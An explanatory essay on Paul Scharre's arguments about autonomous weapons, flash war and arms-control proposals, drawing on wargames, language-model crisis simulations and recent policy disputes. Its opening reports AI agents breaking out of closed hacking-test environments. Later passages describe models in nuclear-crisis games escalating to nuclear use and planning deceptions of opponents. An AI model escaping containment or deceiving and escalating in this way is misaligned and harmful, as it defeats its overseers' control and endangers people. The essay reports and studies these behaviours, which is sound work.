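In December 2025 Scharre thought language models were still too weak at software engineering to act as malware that adapts to its defenders. That judgement was soon out of date. The following summer, four leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, reported that agents had broken out of the closed environments where they were being tested on hacking tasks, according to the summary of Ben Hayum's CNAS report *Sovereign Agents*.

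### Nobody goes to war over a Predator

No two countries have yet fought with large autonomous forces, so researchers have turned to wargames. The research organisation RAND ran one with AI and autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve. This suggests another route to flash war, separate from the competition Scharre describes, in which a government gives its weapons more autonomy because doing so looks threatening.

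RAND presented the work as exploratory, and a single wargame can show only that such escalation is plausible, not how likely it is. Designers of such games also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave, so their assumptions help produce the result.

Lin-Greenberg (2022) offers evidence in the other direction. In *Wargame of Drones*, he examines what people do after a machine is lost, starting with two real cases. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

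Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, each playing a US planning staff. In every team's scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams were told that it was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and all four people aboard had died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

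None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes in retaliation, and all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, randomly shuffling the seven results would produce this split once in 35 times. One team that had lost a drone concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator," while an Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers, who also favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

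This is reassuring about the second stage of a flash war, when governments decide how to respond to a clash between machines. Thirty shots between drones might kill nobody, and leaders might let the matter drop. But the teams lost only one remotely piloted aircraft, had half an hour to talk, and faced no opponent who could respond. Losing a whole swarm in a minute might look more like the start of a war, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a stronger response. He also found in a separate wargame that people may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. Drones could therefore cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous.

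### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also tested what AI systems recommend, though the early results are now outdated because the models have changed so much. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with the details of the scenario.

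Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games against one another or copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action that did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

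Some of Payne's findings bear closely on Scharre's argument. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne also added accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was accidental, which is the kind of confusion about intent that Scharre fears. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had chosen.

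The models also guessed at their opponents' motives and used those guesses to plan deceptions. This counts somewhat against Hunter and Bowen's argument, although the models often guessed wrong when it mattered most.

But Payne's games provide no evidence about speed. Both sides could deliberate as long as they needed before each simultaneous move, and a deadline only set which turn would be the last. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

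League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubt in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the aggression comes from the models. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let them set their own aims. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training texts, which contain far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate these explanations. If League and Dawson are right,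 the danger comes largely from the objectives the models are given, and a real military would certainly give its systems an objective.

The largest test so far found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models thousands of variations of 151 scenarios and asked each question five times. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

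This contradicts Payne less than it seems to, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. Those games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. That is still well short of Payne's 95 per cent, so the design of the games must explain much of the difference.

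Jensen and colleagues' most useful result for Scharre is that a model's answers were unreliable. It gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The language of the question can matter as well. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, scripted nine rounds of a crisis and let the model choose only the tenth move. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

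These results support Scharre's reply to Rodriguez that a model might reason as Petrov did, but that nobody could say how reliably it would do so. They also complicate his point about copied flaws, since two copies of one model may well disagree about the same crisis. But Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, and officers might be just as inconsistent. The models also answered single multiple-choice questions, which cannot show how a crisis develops when two sides keep reacting to each other.

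### Accidental wars and better warning

Scharre concedes that there is no real example of an accidental war in history. Leaders have often miscalculated, but they still chose to fight. He also told 80,000 Hours that a collision between American and Chinese drones would not by itself lead to full-scale war "unless leaders are looking for an excuse".

A more modest version of his claim remains. Rival leaders often take risks to make each other back down, without knowing exactly where war begins, and he thinks autonomous weapons could make this slope toward war "slipperier". If a machine killed people, public anger might make it harder for a president to step back. This fits Lin-Greenberg's results, in which escalation depended on whether people died. On this version of the claim, a flash war would most likely need a crisis already under way.

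AI could make some crises safer. Scharre thinks better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder to prepare, and he points to early 2022, when American intelligence watched Russia gather its forces around Ukraine and shared what it saw with European allies. The warning was accurate, but Russia invaded anyway. His stronger example is the drones over the front in Ukraine, which now make it so hard to mass troops unseen that they have helped keep the front line still.

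In nuclear forces, AI might detect a launch sooner or check a warning against more sources, which would give leaders extra minutes. A country confident that its weapons could survive an attack and be used to retaliate would also be a less tempting target. But AI surveillance can also help an enemy find missile launchers. Scharre thinks a strike that destroyed nearly all of a major power's nuclear weapons is extremely unlikely to succeed, since the attacker would have to find every missile truck and submarine at once. A government might still fear such a strike and build more weapons, and he believes this partly explains China's nuclear expansion. He does not claim to know whether the steadying effects or the dangerous ones will be stronger.

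## What rules does Scharre propose, and where do they stand?

Scharre thinks a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons is out of reach. He proposes narrower rules that military powers might accept because they do not want to lose control of a war. An armed force could adopt some of these rules alone, but others need its rivals' agreement.

### A limit on each side's own weapons

Scharre assumes that autonomous weapons will have accidents whatever the rules, so he wants to limit the damage from each one. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like militaries to build "human circuit breakers" into autonomous weapons and cyberweapons. A weapon could act freely up to a set limit, after which a person would have to approve anything further. This matters most when the supervisor is slow or the enemy has jammed the link, because the weapon would stop at the limit instead of carrying on until somebody stopped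 it.

Scharre gives no figure for the limit. Suppose each of the two invented swarms, which answer each other's shots after two seconds, may fire three shots before a supervisor has to approve more. The first swarm fires by mistake, then again at four and eight seconds. The second fires at two, six and ten seconds. Both have reached their limits, so the clash ends after six shots instead of reaching 30 within a minute. The supervisors still need 60 seconds to work out what happened, but neither swarm fires during the last 50.

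A limit of *n* shots per side allows at most 2*n* shots in all. A limit of ten would allow up to 20, and a limit of 15 or more would make no difference in the first minute.

Because these swarms only return fire, a limit on just one of them would end the clash after six or seven shots. But the limit puts a swarm at a disadvantage when the other side means to attack. If the second swarm had no limit and fired every four seconds whether or not anyone shot back, it would fire 15 shots in the first minute and receive three. If it had also jammed the first swarm's link to its supervisor, the supervisor could not approve more shots even after that minute. An enemy who knew the limit could provoke three shots and then attack.

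The drones in a swarm would also need to share a count of shots fired. If jamming cut them off from one another, each would need its own limit, and 100 drones limited to three shots each could fire 300 in total.

Scharre also said in the interview that war has no good way to call a timeout. A timeout needs a referee with power over both sides, like the exchange that paused trading in 2010. A military can still use circuit breakers, which are limits it puts on its own weapons, without anyone else's permission. But in 2010, trading firms' own automatic shut-offs protected the firms and left some shares with almost no buyers. A swarm that stops firing could similarly leave the troops it was protecting exposed.

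A rival could not easily check such a limit, because it would be part of the software and publishing it would help an attacker. US policy already has a similar rule. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to stop or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. But 30 shots in a minute could easily fall within the intended time and area, so this rule would not necessarily stop a flash war.

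### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Rodriguez asked Scharre to choose one binding international rule for AI in nuclear command, he chose human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. The rule is meant to prevent a machine from acting on a false alarm. Nuclear planners face what he calls the "always/never dilemma": the weapons must always work when a leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Automation might help with both, so militaries are interested in it.

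Human control is official US Defense Department policy, and Britain and France have made similar public statements. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in 2024. In an older interview, Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre had complained that neither China nor Russia had made such a statement publicly. In December 2025, he still wanted Russia to join the other four countries.

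It would be very hard to check whether countries keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Countries can count missile silos, and submarines have to come into port, but human control depends on software and procedures. No nuclear power would let a rival inspect those, because that would reveal weaknesses. Scharre replies that the United States should keep humans in control whatever others do, just as it gave up biological weapons even though some countries might have secret programmes. This is a good reason for a government that already thinks automated launch is unwise, but it's less likely to persuade one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes of a warning.

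"Human control" is also vague, since the Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado was formally in control. Scharre wants the US military to define which uses of AI are acceptable, in secret if necessary. He would let AI look for mobile missile launchers in images but not estimate the probability of an attack.

One of Scharre's two suggestions for making AI safer in early warning is to compare one system's conclusion with that of a different algorithm trained on different data. Nuclear forces already try to detect launches by two independent means, such as satellites and radar. If each AI system wrongly reported an attack in one confusing situation out of 100, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong together only once in 10,000. But neither would have learned from a real surprise attack, so they might well make the same mistakes. Requiring both to agree would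 also make it easier to miss a real attack. If two systems each detected 99 per cent of attacks, and their errors were unrelated, both would detect only about 98 per cent.

Scharre also suggests an AI system deliberately biased to produce arguments that an alarm is false. It would do this even during a real attack, so officers could not treat its output as a second opinion.

### Drones that meet in peacetime

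Scharre's proposed "autonomous incidents agreement" deals with accidents between countries that are not at war. He models it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement required their ships to keep a safe distance and forbade them to simulate attacks on each other. The new one would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces and how each country tells the other what its machines will do.

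With such rules, a government could more easily tell a malfunction from an attack. If both countries had agreed that their drones would turn away at a certain distance, a drone that kept coming would at least be breaking a known rule. This is probably the easiest of Scharre's proposals to check, since each side can track the other's drones and record what they do. He expects countries to drop the rules once a war starts. In December 2025 he still said only that such an agreement "might be worth exploring".

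He also wants countries to share norms for testing, arguing that nobody benefits when a weapon malfunctions and kills people. The United States and many of its allies review new weapons for compliance with the laws of war and encourage other countries to do so. Scharre would promote safety testing in the same way. A country can start this alone and publish its procedures without revealing how its weapons work. He told Harvard International Review that many states reveal little about their legal reviews, so they may be no more open about testing. Better testing would catch many malfunctions, but it could not show how two secret swarms would react to each other.

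### Weapons that target people

Scharre sees some chance of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would still allow those that target equipment, such as tanks, radars, aircraft and ships. Militaries have less need for autonomy against people, who move slowly enough for a human to approve each attack. People inside a targeted tank can also climb out and run away, but someone whom an autonomous weapon had wrongly identified, or who wanted to surrender, might have no way to make it stop. Scharre also worries that a military could send swarms after everyone whom an algorithm had labelled an enemy based on their phone contacts, location or social media.

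Scharre admits that the war in Ukraine weakens the military part of this argument, because both sides use drones against individual soldiers and jamming makes autonomy useful for those attacks too.

Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, distinguishes by location instead. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. Scharre's ban would allow an autonomous attack on a tank in a crowded street, but Ramos would leave that decision to a person. His own example shows that people also make mistakes. In August 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted radio messages all indicated the same enemy position. He approved the attack, which hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that pointed out contradictions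 in the reports might have helped.

Compliance is difficult to judge from the weapon alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission on their own. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, but an inspector could not confirm that by looking at the drone. A drone built to find vehicles might also need only new software to find people.

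The ban would protect civilians more than it would prevent a flash war. It would not cover attacks on crewed aircraft, which count as equipment, and in Lin-Greenberg's wargame the loss of a crew led every team to recommend retaliation.

### Should there be a full ban?

Scharre understands why people want to ban all autonomous weapons, but in December 2025 he pointed out that no major military power supported a ban. Many of the campaigners come from the movement that won bans on landmines and cluster munitions after the Cold War. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, countries have started to reconsider their views on landmines. He says anyone who wants to forbid Ukrainians a weapon that might help them needs a very strong case. He judges an agreement by whether states obey it.

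China's position is not entirely clear. Hiebert writes in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Beijing has at times expressed support for some kind of ban while its military tries to automate almost every part of warfare.

Campaigners reply that the alternative is to trust militaries to restrain themselves. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards, citing its refusal to accept limits that Anthropic had set on the use of Anthropic's AI. Campaigners also want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate. They have some reason to hurry, since according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets by itself, in February 2025.

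The two sides disagree mainly about whether a treaty is worth having without the strongest militaries. Hiebert wants middle powers to write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. That might eventually change what armies regard as acceptable, but in the meantime it would do little about a clash in the Taiwan Strait, because the countries most likely to have swarms there would not have signed.

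The opposite objection is that any limit helps a rival who has none. Pentagon leaders say that to stay ahead, they need the best AI without a supplier's guardrails. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for removing bureaucratic barriers to using AI. Scharre, writing for CNAS, agrees that the Pentagon should move faster but says its institutions slow it down, not ethics or policy. He also argues that militaries need rules so that their weapons work as intended. He writes that the loss of trust in the Patriot did more harm than the two accidents themselves.

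This is a good answer on testing, but a circuit breaker still has a drawback, since a swarm that stops after three shots can lose to one that keeps firing. A military could set a low limit during a standoff and raise it in wartime, but someone would then have to decide whether the war had started.

### What the Pentagon requires

Scharre's group wrote the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in 2023. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2016 American diplomats told the UN that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

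The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has chosen. Just Security describes a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones are allowed to look for them one by one. If they are, the operator's choice begins to look like permission to search an area.

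In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also required officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against its policy.

That order followed the dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, at least until its models could reliably avoid hitting civilians and friendly troops. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected these conditions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from working with military contractors. The Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's head of national security said the company would provide its models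 only through the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, think the two sides were partly arguing about different things. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, they write that people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a Terminator. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They also doubt that language models would add much to such weapons at present, because a weapon needs narrow software that can run on board and that its makers can test thoroughly.

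Horowitz and Kahn distinguish weapons from the AI systems that recommend targets to commanders. Directive 3000.09 is about weapons, but Scharre expects the largest changes in command and control, which leaves a gap in the rules. An officer could approve every target and still depend almost entirely on the information the software selected. Horowitz, who oversaw the office that revised the directive, discussed this danger in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, which described it as "generals over-trusting their dashboards".

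### The summits and the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed military AI more broadly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023 but not the 2024 declaration, which the United States and more than 60 other countries supported. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel were not among them. The declaration drew on a report in which international experts called for human responsibility from design and testing onwards and for a rule that AI must never be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

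Scharre favours modest rules because major powers might accept them, so it is awkward for him that they have turned down a declaration much milder than a ban. He could still hope for more from direct talks between rivals, where each government would get something specific in return.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that in September 2026 a group of government experts adopted its report on three years of work. The experts had agreed on how to characterise the weapons but not on how to define them.

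The member states met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). After Russian objections over procedure and a night of arguing about a few words, the states agreed to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

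According to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the chair described this as a decision to start drafting an international instrument. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the states have agreed to work on a text but have not promised to be bound by it. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) had warned that treating the talks as "ban or bust" could hide points on which states already agree. States might find such agreement on a narrower rule, such as Scharre's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

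The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Scharre had already said in the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024) that it was an open question whether countries would agree at all. Some observers now want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could stay away but could not veto a treaty among the others.
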